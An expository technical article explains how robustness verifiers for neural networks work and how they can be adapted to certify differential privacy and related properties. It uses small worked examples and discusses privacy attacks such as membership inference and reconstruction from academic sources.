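# Certifying Adversarial Robustness and Privacy Together in Neural Network Verification

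## What robustness verifiers prove and what differential privacy promises

Neural network verification proves mathematically that a trained network meets a specification on every input in a given range. The most studied property is robustness, which means that a small change to the input does not change the network's answer. Differential privacy, which comes from the study of statistical databases, limits how much a computation's output can depend on any one person's record. A hospital that releases a diagnostic network may need both guarantees.

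Robustness papers usually write ε for the size of the input change, while privacy papers write ε for privacy loss. Below, r is the size of an input change and ε is the privacy loss.

"Privacy" can also refer to the training records, the inputs or the weights. Training records are private if the finished model reveals little about who was in the dataset. Separately, a person who submits an input for classification may want to hide that input, and a model's owner may want it verified without showing anyone the weights. Differential privacy, as machine learning normally uses it, protects only the training records.

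### Classifiers and local robustness

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies an activation function to every resulting number. The usual activation function in verification is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a ReLU network as one in which every layer uses ReLU or no activation, so the network computes a piecewise linear function. A classifier computes one score per label and outputs the label with the highest score.

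An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to change the label a network gives it. A network is locally robust at an input x, for a distance r, if it gives the same label to every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r, so there are no adversarial examples within that distance of x. The most common distance measure is L∞, the largest change to any single coordinate. On images with pixel values from 0 to 1, r = 1/255 lets every pixel change at once by up to one brightness step.

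Verifiers check the same property numerically, using the margin, which is the score of the predicted label minus the highest score of any other label. If the margin stays above zero throughout the neighbourhood, the label cannot change there. So a verifier needs the lowest margin in the neighbourhood, or at least a lower bound on it.

This property covers only one input and its surroundings, and it does not guarantee that the label is right, though some definitions do require the true label, including the one in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017). Bollig explains that verification uses this limited property because nobody can formally define when a picture shows a dog, and anyone who could would hardly need the network. The choice of r also matters. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues,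 2022) points out that a negligible r shows little about real robustness, while with a large enough r the altered image may reasonably belong to another class.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it certifies every true one, given enough time. When a sound but incomplete verifier fails to find a proof, it returns "unknown", which is not evidence that an adversarial example exists. Verification is decidable for ReLU networks, but it is NP-hard, and every known exact method can take exponential time in the worst case. Meng and colleagues write that developers want soundness, completeness and a reasonable running time, and that recent tools mostly give up completeness. A complete verifier can also fail to reach an answer if it hits a time limit.

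### Four ways to verify one small network

A small network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden neurons that compute z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, then apply ReLU to get y₁ and y₂. Label B's score is y₁ + y₂, and label A's score is always 2.5. The hidden neurons come from a worked example in *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (Zelazny, Wu and colleagues, 2022), and the fixed score for A turns them into a classifier. At the input (0, 0), B's score is 0, so the network predicts A with a margin of 2.5. A robustness verifier has to determine whether the network still predicts A everywhere within r = 1, that is, when both inputs range from −1 to 1.

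B's score peaks at 2, for instance at the input (1, 0), so the margin never falls below 0.5. The verifiers differ in how much of this they can prove.

Interval bound propagation pushes ranges through the network layer by layer. Both z₁ and z₂ lie between −2 and 2, so y₁ and y₂ lie between 0 and 2, and B scores at most 4. This guarantees a margin of only −1.5, so the result is "unknown". The bound on B is loose because z₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 while z₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1, and the method ignores this conflict by treating z₁ and z₂ as independent. Its advantage is that it takes little more computation than running the network. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found that the bounds can be weak on ordinary networks but are tight on networks trained with a suitable procedure.

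Linear bound propagation keeps the conflict in view by carrying formulas instead of ranges. Its best-known form is CROWN, from Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. If a neuron's input z lies between l and u, and that range straddles zero, CROWN encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line is u/(u − l) · (z − l). The lower one is a·z, for any slope a between 0 and 1. Here l = −2 and u = 2, so each y is at most ½(z + 2), and therefore

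y₁ + y₂ ≤ ½(z₁ + z₂) + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The input x₂ has cancelled out. The guaranteed margin rises to −0.5, but the result is still "unknown". In a deeper network, CROWN repeats the substitution backwards from the output to the input. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line where a neuron's weight in the formula is positive and the lower line where it is negative. With m layers of n neurons, the amount of computation grows as m²n³. Zhang and colleagues certified networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core, at a time when the exact solver Reluplex could need several hours for 300 neurons.

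An exact encoding gives up no precision. Tjeng and colleagues write each ReLU as a few linear constraints plus one yes/no variable a. For the neurons above, the constraints are

y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y ≤ z + 2(1 − a), y ≤ 2a, with a equal to 0 or 1.

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0, so the constraints describe the ReLU exactly. They form a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), and the verifier uses a solver to search the neighbourhood for a point where B scores at least 2.5. The solver finds that no such point exists, which proves that B scores below 2.5 throughout the neighbourhood. If one existed, the solver would return it as a candidate adversarial example. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, adding the last two constraints gives y ≤ ½(z + 2), which is CROWN's upper line again.

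Only neurons whose input can be either negative or positive, which Tjeng and colleagues call unstable, need a yes/no variable. Many neurons in their networks were stable, so they could verify some networks with over 100,000 ReLUs. For one classifier of handwritten digits, they found an adversarial example at r = 0.1 for 4.38% of test images and proved the classifier robust on the rest.

Branch and bound reaches exact answers by splitting the problem into cases. Here the linear bound of 3 is too loose, so it splits on the sign of z₁. If z₁ ≤ 0, then y₁ = 0 and B scores at most 2, which is enough. If z₁ ≥ 0, then y₁ = z₁, but the linear bound on B's score is still 3, so it splits again on the sign of z₂. When z₂ ≥ 0, B scores z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ ≤ 2. When z₂ ≤ 0, B scores z₁ ≤ 2. Every case now has a margin of at least 0.5, which completes the proof. In the worst case the number of cases doubles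 with each unstable neuron, so the number of splits a proof takes depends on how tight the bounds are.

Since the hidden neurons have no biases, all the bounds on B's score grow in proportion to r. Each method therefore has its own largest distance up to which it can certify A:

| Verifier | Bound on B's score at r = 1 | Guaranteed margin at r = 1 | Certifies A for r below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 4 | −1.5 | 0.625 |
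| Linear bounds (CROWN) | 3 | −0.5 | 0.833 |
| MILP or branch and bound | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

A certified radius depends on both the network and the verifier. A reader who sees a radius of 0.625 cannot tell whether the network fails at 0.7 or the verifier's bounds were too loose to certify a larger radius.

The strongest current tools combine these ideas. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition, tunes the slopes of the lower lines by gradient ascent (the α), feeds the case splits into the bound propagation (the β), and runs on graphics processors. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that it settled 3,164 instances in the main track, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. The benchmarks included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of the properties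 checked on it let only one pixel vary. The vision transformers had only two or three layers because their proposers had to shrink them to make verification feasible.

The competition also shows that a verification method can be sound on paper while its code is not. Eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner did so once and the fourth-placed tool 94 times. Rounding is one known hazard, because the proofs assume real numbers but computers use floating-point numbers. One remedy is to check the verifier's evidence separately. *TorchLean* (2026) describes a setup in which an external verifier produces a certificate and the proof assistant Lean checks it.

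Randomized smoothing is a probabilistic method that needs no access to the network's internals. It builds a new classifier from the original by adding random Gaussian noise to the input many times, classifying each noisy copy, and returning the most common label. Two nearby inputs produce heavily overlapping distributions of noisy copies, so the share of copies given each label cannot differ much between them. If the most common label leads by a wide enough margin, no other label can overtake it within a radius that depends on the lead and the amount of noise. This works for networks far too large for the methods above, but the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. Because sampling only estimates the label shares, the certificate holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

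### Membership inference

Robustness guarantees do not cover the privacy of the people in the training data. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a record, such as a patient's scan, queries a network to infer whether that record was in its training set. The attack works because networks tend to fit their training examples more closely than new ones. In the simplest version, the attacker computes the network's loss on the record, a measure of its error, and guesses "member" when the loss is below some threshold. An attacker who sees only labels can measure how far the input must move before the label changes, since training examples often lie farther from the decision boundary. Revealing membership can itself harm a person. If everyone in the training set had the same illness, for example, membership reveals the diagnosis.

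Other attacks extract more, such as one cited in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) that recovered images from a facial recognition system using only queries. The paper's own defence is designed to protect against a much stronger opponent, who knows the training procedure, has the trained model's weights and may even control all of the training data except the one record under attack.

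### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) is a property of a randomized procedure, which may be an entire training run. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two adjacent datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Definitions of "adjacent" datasets vary, so comparing two certificates requires checking which definition each uses. Abadi and colleagues call two datasets adjacent if one contains a record that the other lacks. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for datasets of the same size that differ in one record. Replacing a record means removing one and adding another, so a guarantee of ε under the first definition may weaken to 2ε under the second.

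A survey that asks people whether they have ever evaded tax can illustrate what ε = 1 permits. Each respondent secretly tosses a coin that lands heads 73.1% of the time, then tells the truth on heads and lies on tails. An evader therefore says "yes" with probability 0.731, and a non-evader with probability 0.269. The ratio of these probabilities is about 2.72, or e¹, so the procedure satisfies the definition with ε = 1 and δ = 0. If an eavesdropper hears "yes", a 50% belief that the respondent evaded tax should rise to 73%, and a 1% belief to 2.7%.

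When δ = 0, the output can multiply anyone's odds about a single record by at most e^ε. That factor is 1.1 at ε = 0.1 but about 2,981 at ε = 8, enough in the worst case to move an attacker from even odds to 99.97% certainty. For membership inference, let S be the set of outputs on which the attacker guesses "member". Then the share of members the attacker correctly identifies is at most e^ε times the false-alarm rate, plus δ. With ε = 1 and a 1% false-alarm rate, the attacker identifies at most about 2.7% of members, plus δ.

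The δ term allows for a small chance that the main bound fails. Abadi and colleagues want δ to be below one over the number of records. This limit matters because a procedure that publishes one randomly chosen record in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ equal to that fraction.

How much noise a computation needs depends on its sensitivity, the most its result can change when one record changes. Global sensitivity takes the worst case over all pairs of adjacent datasets. Local sensitivity fixes one dataset and looks only at its neighbours. The gap between them can be enormous. Consider the median of three numbers between 0 and 100, where a neighbour replaces one number. For 10, 11 and 12, no replacement moves the median by more than 1, so the local sensitivity is 1. But changing 0, 0, 100 into 0, 100, 100 moves it from 0 to 100, so the global sensitivity is 100. Calibrating noise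 to the local figure is tempting and unsafe, because the amount of noise then depends on the data and can itself leak information. (Smooth sensitivity is a local bound adjusted to make this safe.)

The Laplace mechanism adds noise to a number before releasing it. The noise comes from a two-sided exponential distribution with scale S/ε, where S is the global sensitivity. Moving the true answer by at most S changes the probability density at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, so the release is ε-differentially private. The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σS and needs a nonzero δ. Abadi and colleagues quote the condition δ ≥ ⅘·exp(−(σε)²/2), valid for ε below 1. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this requires σ to be at least about 9.5.

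Noise can't be added to a label such as "cat" as it can to a number, so labels can be chosen privately with the exponential mechanism instead. It scores each option and picks it with probability proportional to exp(ε · score / 2Δ), where Δ is the most that one record can change any score. Suppose ten networks, trained on separate parts of a dataset, vote 7 to 3 for label A over label B, and the vote counts are the scores. Each record can affect only one network, so it can change either count by at most 1, and Δ = 1. With ε = 1, the mechanism picks A with probability 88% and B with probability 12%.

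Under basic composition, privacy losses add up, so running two procedures with ε = 1 on the same data gives a total ε of at most 2, and the δ terms add in the same way. Group privacy works similarly. If δ = 0, a person who contributed five records gets protection at 5ε. Post-processing a private output cannot weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again. Running a robustness verifier on privately trained weights therefore adds no privacy loss, provided that the inputs it checks do not come from the training set.

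### Training with clipped gradients and noise

Training normally proceeds by stochastic gradient descent. At each step the algorithm draws a small random batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss (the direction in weight space along which the error rises fastest) and moves the weights a little the opposite way. Adding noise to the finished weights looks like the obvious way to make this private. Abadi and colleagues rejected it because nobody had a useful, tight account of how those weights depend on the data, and noise scaled to the worst case would ruin the model. They put the noise inside training instead, in an algorithm called DP-SGD. One step goes as follows:

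1. Draw a batch by including each of the N training examples independently with probability q, for an expected batch size of L = qN.
2. Compute the gradient for each example separately.
3. Clip every gradient g to length at most C by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g‖). With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), of length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
4. Sum the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each coordinate, and divide by L.
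5. Move the weights against the result.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) still states essentially the same update. Clipping has to come before averaging because it limits how much any one example can contribute. With C = 1, σ = 4 and a batch of 600 examples, one example's clipped gradient has length at most 1, while the noise has standard deviation 4 in every coordinate. If all 600 gradients point in the same direction, their sum can reach length 600, so that direction remains detectable despite the noise.

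A privacy accountant, a procedure that tracks the accumulated loss, then computes the total ε for the whole run. Post-processing preserves differential privacy, so if every use of the data goes through a private gradient, the final model is private too, as *Privacy-Preserving Models for Legal Natural Language Processing* (2022) explains. Better accounting gives a much smaller ε. For 10,000 steps with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best general composition theorem available to Abadi and colleagues gave ε ≈ 9.34, while their own method, the moments accountant, gave ε ≈ 1.26. Both values describe the same training run, just as the loose and tight bounds above described the same small network.

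The accounting also assumes that batches are sampled independently, which is often not how the code works. Abadi and colleagues make this assumption in their analysis but say that, in practice, the data is shuffled and split into batches for efficiency. A certificate based on independent sampling does not prove the same privacy guarantee for software that shuffles.

DP-SGD requires a lot of computation, and *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) reports that its slowest part is computing a separate gradient for each example. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) adds that the noise often reduces accuracy considerably, that results depend heavily on settings such as the clipping threshold, and that the method can amplify existing biases. An alternative is private prediction, which leaves training unchanged and adds noise to each answer. Sosnin and colleagues observe that it usually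 calibrates this noise to global sensitivity, which adds more noise than necessary when the model's answer is stable for the dataset at hand.

### The same question about inputs and datasets

Robustness verifiers prove that a network's answer is stable. A network is locally robust at an input if the label stays the same under every change to that input of size up to r. Local sensitivity is the furthest the output can move when one record in a given dataset changes. If an input's label is the same for every neighbouring dataset, its local sensitivity is zero, and at that dataset the label reveals nothing about whether any one person took part. Bollig's list of properties that can be stated formally already includes a close match, which is that two networks give the same label on every input in a set. If the second network is the one that the same training would have produced without a particular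 record, this property becomes a statement about privacy.

Differential privacy is only partly like robustness. It must hold for all datasets, so stability around one dataset is not enough. An input affects the label through a single pass of the network, but a training record affects it through thousands of gradient steps, each starting from weights that earlier steps have changed. Sosnin and colleagues conclude that existing verifiers do not apply directly to changes in the training data. A proof has to cover the entire training run, and they do this by bounding all the weights that the run could reach.

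## Stating what is to be certified

"Robust and private" can refer to at least seven properties. They differ in whether the input or the training set changes, whether the attacker sees one label or all the weights, and whether the guarantee is yes-or-no or a bound on probabilities. Proving one property rarely proves another, so a certificate has to specify which one it covers.

| Property | What varies | What the attacker sees | Form of the guarantee |
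|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | The input, by up to r | Possibly everything, including the weights | Yes or no: one label throughout the neighbourhood |
| Local differential classification privacy (LDCP) | The input, by up to r, and the training set, by one missing record | Labels of inputs in the neighbourhood | Yes or no: one label from every network |
| Label stability | Up to k training records | The label of one input | Yes or no: the label stays the same |
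| Individual differential privacy (iDP) of labels | One record of one given dataset | Labels of any inputs | Each answer's probability changes by a factor of at most e^ε |
| Differential privacy of training | One record of any dataset | The weights | (ε, δ), for the network and anything computed from it |
| Differential privacy of prediction | One record of any dataset | A limited number of answers | (ε, δ) per answer, adding up over answers |
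| Privacy of the queried input | The input, by up to r | The label returned for it | The attacker can barely tell nearby inputs apart |

### Properties that compare several networks

LDCP extends local robustness to the training set. Reshef, Kabaha and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Local Differential Classification Privacy*, start with a network and imagine repeating its training once for each record, leaving that record out. The network is LDCP at a neighbourhood if it and all these leave-one-out networks give one and the same label to every input there. With 10,000 training records, this is a claim about 10,001 networks. (Their tool, Sphynx, avoids training most of them.)

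The choice of neighbourhood determines which attacks the certificate covers. Setting r = 0 covers an attacker who asks only for the label of that exact input, but not one who keeps altering the input to see how far away the label changes, because those queries fall outside the neighbourhood. Reshef and colleagues propose checking a list of inputs with r = 0. A neighbourhood can also let a sensitive feature, such as gender, take any value while fixing all the others.

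Label stability concerns a single input but allows more changes to the data. Sosnin and colleagues call a prediction "certified stable" if the label stays the same for every network that training could produce after someone removes up to k records, or replaces up to k with arbitrary ones. They call it "certified correct" if that label is also the true one. These certificates assume that the order of the data, the initial weights and settings such as the learning rate stay fixed. If a hospital retrains with a new learning rate after a patient withdraws, the certificate no longer applies.

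iDP keeps the probabilities of differential privacy but limits the comparison to one dataset. Soria-Comas, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2016), in *Individual Differential Privacy*, define it for a given dataset D. A procedure M satisfies ε-iDP if, for every neighbour D′ of D and every set S of outputs,

e^(−ε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] ≤ Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Differential privacy demands this of every pair of neighbours, including pairs that have nothing to do with D.

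Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers*, apply iDP to a service that returns only labels. They treat each possible input x as a separate query to the dataset, which trains a classifier on D with a fixed random seed and returns its label for x. This definition makes explicit how the label depends on D, although nobody retrains for each query in practice. If D and all its neighbours lead to the same label for x, the query has a local sensitivity of zero and satisfies iDP with ε = 0 without any noise. Otherwise, they call x a leaking input. They consider only neighbours formed by removing one record from D, so the guarantee protects people who are in the dataset but does not cover the effect of adding someone.

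### Four networks and two inputs

Suppose a lender trains a tiny network on three people's incomes: 20, 30 and 100 thousand euros. Training sets a single parameter m to their average. For an income x, the score of "high" is x − m and the score of "low" is 0, so the network outputs "high" when x is above m.

| Incomes in the training set | m | Label at 28 | Label at 68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 100 (full network) | 50 | low | high |
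| 30, 100 | 65 | low | high |
| 20, 100 | 60 | low | high |
| 20, 30 | 25 | **high** | high |

Let r = 20. The full network is locally robust at 28, since it classifies every income from 8 to 48 as "low". But the network trained without the income of 100 classifies 28 as "high". An attacker who knows the other two incomes and the training procedure can therefore query the network at 28 and infer from the output "low" that the third person took part.

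At 68 all four networks output "high", so this label reveals nothing about whether any one person took part. The prediction isn't robust, though, because the full network outputs "low" at 48. The margin also doesn't show which prediction leaks, since it is 22 at the leaking input and 18 at the other.

LDCP with r = 20 fails at both inputs but holds at 90, because every income from 70 to 110 is above all four values of m. It would not hold at 90 if a record could be replaced, since changing the income of 20 to 300 raises the average to about 143 and makes 90 "low".

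The person whose data leaks at 28 is the outlier. Something similar happens in real training. *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) cites an analysis of DP-SGD in which isolated records get looser privacy bounds than those with similar neighbours.

The robust prediction at 28 protects the customer who submits that income, because "Low" does not reveal whether the customer earns 28 or 45. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formalise this protection in *Robust Privacy*. If the label stays the same within distance r with confidence at least 1 − α, an attacker who sees the label gains an advantage of at most α/2 in telling the submitted input from any other input in that neighbourhood. At 99.9% confidence, this bound is 0.0005. The label still reveals that the customer earns no more than 50, and it can expose a training record even when it hides the customer's exact income.

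### Why a single network cannot be differentially private

Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that produced the network. The lender's value m = 50 could come from averaging the incomes, from averaging them and adding noise, or from a program that outputs 50 whatever the data. That program has perfect privacy, with ε = 0, and plain averaging has none. The weights are identical in all three cases, so no verifier can tell from them which procedure was used.

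The averaging procedure has no finite ε, and the proof takes one pair of datasets. Let S contain only the output 50. Training on all three incomes gives 50 with probability 1. Training without the income of 100 gives 25, so the probability of 50 is 0. The definition then requires

1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ,

which no finite ε can satisfy unless δ = 1, and δ = 1 allows any procedure at all.

The same argument works for any deterministic training whose output depends on its data. If two datasets lead to different networks, we can turn one dataset into the other by adding or removing one record at a time. At some step the network must change, and the inequality fails for the neighbouring datasets on either side of that step. Reshef and colleagues write that only randomized algorithms can satisfy differential privacy. The one exception is a deterministic procedure that ignores its data, which is useless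 for training.

Training normally uses random numbers to set the initial weights and choose the batches, but Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen fix the random seed, which makes training a deterministic function of the dataset. This helps verification because any difference between two networks must then come from the missing record. But it also removes the randomness that differential privacy needs. Even DP-SGD loses its guarantee against an attacker who knows the seed and can reproduce the noise.

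A robustness verifier needs only the network from one training run, but a privacy verifier has to compare that run with other, hypothetical runs.

iDP makes such a comparison useful even when training is deterministic. At 28 the label "low" has probability 1 with the full dataset and 0 without the income of 100, so iDP fails for every finite ε. At 68 the label is the same for all the leave-one-out networks, so it satisfies iDP with ε = 0. It does not satisfy differential privacy, because some other trio of incomes has an average close enough to 68 for one person to change the label.

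### From a yes or no to a probability

A verifier either proves that a label is stable or fails to prove it, whereas differential privacy limits probabilities. The two have to be connected, and both of the following methods use noise to do so.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's system, LUCID, returns the network's predicted label when it can prove that label stable, and otherwise chooses a label with the exponential mechanism. The mechanism scores the predicted label 1 and every other label 0. With two labels, it returns the predicted label 62% of the time at ε = 1 and 92% of the time at ε = 5. This guarantees iDP for the service's answers, not for the network's weights. LUCID needs to prove stability for as many inputs as possible, because each failed proof leads to a noisy answer.

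Sosnin and colleagues aim for full differential privacy, which requires a stronger certificate. If a two-class network's label stays the same when any k records are replaced, its smooth sensitivity is at most e^(−βk), where β can be as large as ε/6. They add noise to the 0 or 1 label and round the result to 0 or 1 using a threshold of 0.5. The noise comes from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values more often than a Gaussian, and its scale is 6/ε times the sensitivity bound. For ε = 2, the final label is wrong about 1.3% of the time with a certificate for k = 15, compared with 18% for Laplace noise based on global sensitivity, which needs no certificate. With a certificate for only k = 3, the error rate is 36%, so using a weak certificate can produce more errors than using none.

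They also state that any upper bound on the smooth sensitivity will do, but this condition is too weak. An incomplete verifier might certify k = 15 for one dataset and only k = 3 for its neighbour. The wrong label would then be 28 times as likely on the second dataset as on the first, while ε = 2 allows a factor of only 7.4. A proof of differential privacy requires the noise level itself to change gradually between neighbouring datasets, and a sound bound on each dataset separately does not ensure that.

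### Should a guarantee cover only one dataset?

Supporters of iDP argue that differential privacy protects hypothetical datasets as well as the actual one. Soria-Comas and colleagues give the example of 99 records, of which 90 are 1 and the rest are 0. Changing one record cannot change the median, so iDP allows its exact release. Differential privacy still requires noise, because one change could move the median of a more evenly split dataset. They maintain that iDP gives each individual the same protection as differential privacy, since the data holder only answers from the actual dataset.

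In tests on four datasets, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen provided iDP with ε = 0 at an average accuracy loss of 1.4%, compared with 12.7% for two differentially private training methods. The comparison is not exact, because those methods protect every possible dataset and one of them also protects the weights. iDP is also easier to check, because a dataset has a finite number of leave-one-out networks. *Conciliating Privacy and Utility in Data Releases via Individual Differential Privacy* (2023) adds that differential privacy is often weak in practice, because practitioners need ε values much larger than the 0.01 and 0.1 it considers safe if their results are to stay useful.

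One objection is that a data holder using iDP cannot make the same promise to someone deciding whether to contribute data. *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) describes a commitment that taking part in a study will not affect you, whatever other data exists. Under iDP, the noise depends on who else joins. Soria-Comas and colleagues reply that the data holder knows the dataset by the time it answers queries. This reply works for a fixed dataset, but if the lender adds a fourth income and retrains, it needs a new certificate.

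iDP also offers less protection to groups. It keeps composition and post-processing but, as Soria-Comas and colleagues acknowledge, loses group privacy, which holds for every differentially private mechanism, as *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) explains. The usual proof moves from one dataset to a neighbour and then to that neighbour's neighbour, applying the same bound at each step. Under iDP the second step would involve a different mechanism, with noise set for a different dataset, so the bounds don't chain together. A family of five in the training set gets no automatic guarantee at 5ε.

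The most serious objection comes from Protivash, Durrell and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Aggressive Relaxations of Differential Privacy*. They recovered an entire dataset through a mechanism that satisfies iDP, with a total ε as small as they liked. Each query tests whether more than b people have some attribute, such as an income in a given range. The mechanism adds noise, with scale 1/ε, only when the true count is b or b + 1, because only then can changing a single record change the answer. At ε = 10⁻¹⁰ the noise runs into the billions, so its presence is obvious. The attacker tries different values of b to find where the noise starts, which reveals the exact count.

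Fully reconstructing a bank's records of 45,211 people, with 17 attributes each, took 5.4 million queries and a total ε of about 0.0005. Testing whether one known person was in the data took two queries. Adding noise to every answer did not help, because the attacker can repeat a query and measure how widely the answers vary. This test identified the noise level correctly in all 2 million simulations, each with 1,000 repetitions. The ε values add up as expected under composition, but a tiny total does not mean that the answers revealed little.

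The same attack works on labels. If the lender adds noise only where the label is unstable, its service answers at random for incomes between 25 and 65 and exactly elsewhere. When ε is tiny, each noisy answer is close to a coin toss, and 15 tosses all come out the same only about once in 16,000 attempts. An attacker can find both ends of the noisy range by repeating queries, or by trying slightly different incomes if the service stores its answers. The attacker then knows that the two lowest incomes average 25 and the two highest average 65. If the attacker is the person who earns 30, the other two must earn 20 and 100. Without protection, the network would have revealed only the average of all three incomes.

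Protivash and colleagues trace the problem to the definition, which allows the noise level to depend on the data and so lets that information leak at any ε. If the mechanism must be chosen independently of the data and must protect every pair of neighbours that could arise, the definition becomes differential privacy again. They suggest a real fix would probably need something like smooth sensitivity.

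Publishing a stability certificate creates the same risk more directly. Anyone who reads that the label is stable at 66 but not at 64 learns, without querying the network, that the upper end of the noisy range lies between those values. Lists of stable inputs therefore need as much protection as the training data. LDCP and label stability are best suited to a developer or auditor who is already allowed to see that data and wants to know which predictions depend on one person. If outsiders will receive the weights or can query the network freely, the certificate should be for differential privacy. The US standards agency NIST (2025) has published guidelines for evaluating differential privacy claims.

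## Choosing a robustness verifier and adapting it

All the methods used earlier to check the small network also work for privacy once the weights, which are fixed numbers in robustness verification, are treated as unknowns.

If only one person's record matters, an ordinary verifier is enough. A hospital can retrain its network without that patient's record and run the verifier on both networks. It can also combine the two into a single network with fixed weights and twice as many neurons, in which both halves receive the same input and have no connections between them. Any verifier for ReLU networks can handle the combined network.

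With 30,000 records, the hospital would have to train and verify 30,000 networks. Reshef and colleagues replace them with one interval network, in which each weight is a range that covers its value in all 30,000. Because the ranges are independent, the interval network also includes combinations of weights that no dataset would produce, such as one weight from the first network and another from the second. Reshef and colleagues accept this because the relations between weights result from many training steps, and they expect any simple description of those relations to be too loose to use.

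### One neuron with fixed and interval weights

Suppose a neuron in the full network computes z = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 before its ReLU. In the leave-one-out networks, the first weight lies between 1.9 and 2.1, the second between −1.1 and −0.9, and the bias between 0.4 and 0.6. The input is (0.5, 0.3).

| | z at r = 0 | z at r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.5 |
| Interval weights | 1.02 to 1.38 | 0.72 to 1.68 |

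Verifying robustness at r = 0 is trivial because running the network once gives the answer. With interval weights, though, even a single input produces a range of values at the first layer, and each later layer widens that range.

Interval propagation needs little modification. It now has to multiply ranges by ranges, rather than only ranges by numbers. According to Sosnin and colleagues, this takes at most four times as much computation as the ordinary operation.

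MILP is harder to adapt. The equation z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is linear when w₁ and w₂ are fixed, but if they are unknowns, w₁x₁ is a product of two variables and the constraint becomes quadratic, which makes the problem much harder to solve.

### Keeping the constraints linear

Reshef and colleagues remove the weights from the problem altogether. They replace the equation with two inequalities, one using the lowest weights and one using the highest:

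1.9x₁ − 1.1x₂ + 0.4 ≤ z ≤ 2.1x₁ − 0.9x₂ + 0.6.

This loses no precision when the inputs are non-negative, because a larger weight then always gives a larger product, so every z between the two sides is the output of some choice of weights within the ranges. Reshef and colleagues prove that their verifier is sound, and that it is also complete when the inputs to every layer are non-negative. This completeness applies to the interval network, so the proof fails if the real networks all agree on a label but one of the spurious mixtures does not.

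The argument also assumes that each weight belongs to a single neuron. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in the input. The inequalities allow a shared weight to take a different value at each position, so the bounds remain sound but are no longer exact.

Hidden layers meet the condition automatically because a ReLU never outputs a negative number, but the network's own inputs need preparation. Reshef and colleagues scaled numerical features to between 0 and 1 and encoded each category as the cosine and sine of an angle between 0 and 90 degrees, which are never negative.

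Skipping this preparation can produce false certificates. Many developers centre their features on zero, so inputs can be negative. Suppose x₁ = −0.5. The product w₁x₁ lies between −1.05 and −0.95, but the inequalities would require it to be at least −0.95 and at most −1.05, which is impossible. The solver then finds no solution to the constraints, which counts as proof in a MILP verifier that no counterexample exists.

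For inputs that can be negative, Reshef and colleagues add a penalty term. If x is never below some number x_L, they split it into x − x_L, which is non-negative, and the constant x_L. This moves each bound outwards by

(u − l) · max(0, −x_L),

where l and u are the ends of the weight's range. For w₁ and inputs down to −1, the penalty is 0.2 on each side. Shifting the inputs after training does not avoid it, because the shift moves a multiple of the uncertain weight into the bias and widens the bias by exactly the same amount. The scaling has to happen before training.

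Sosnin and colleagues use a more general repair, the McCormick envelope, which dates from 1976. It introduces a new variable c for the product w·x and encloses it with four linear inequalities. If w lies between l and u, and x between x_L and x_U, they are

c ≥ l·x + w·x_L − l·x_L,
c ≥ u·x + w·x_U − u·x_U,
c ≤ l·x + w·x_U − l·x_U,
c ≤ u·x + w·x_L − u·x_L.

Each line follows from multiplying two quantities whose signs are known. For example, w − l and x − x_L are both non-negative, so their product is too, and expanding it gives the first line. For w₁ and an input between −1 and 1, the four lines together place the product between 2x₁ − 0.1 and 2x₁ + 0.1.

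| x₁ | True range of w₁x₁ | With the penalty term | McCormick envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2.1 to −1.9 | −2.1 to −1.9 | −2.1 to −1.9 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| 1 | 1.9 to 2.1 | 1.7 to 2.3 | 1.9 to 2.1 |

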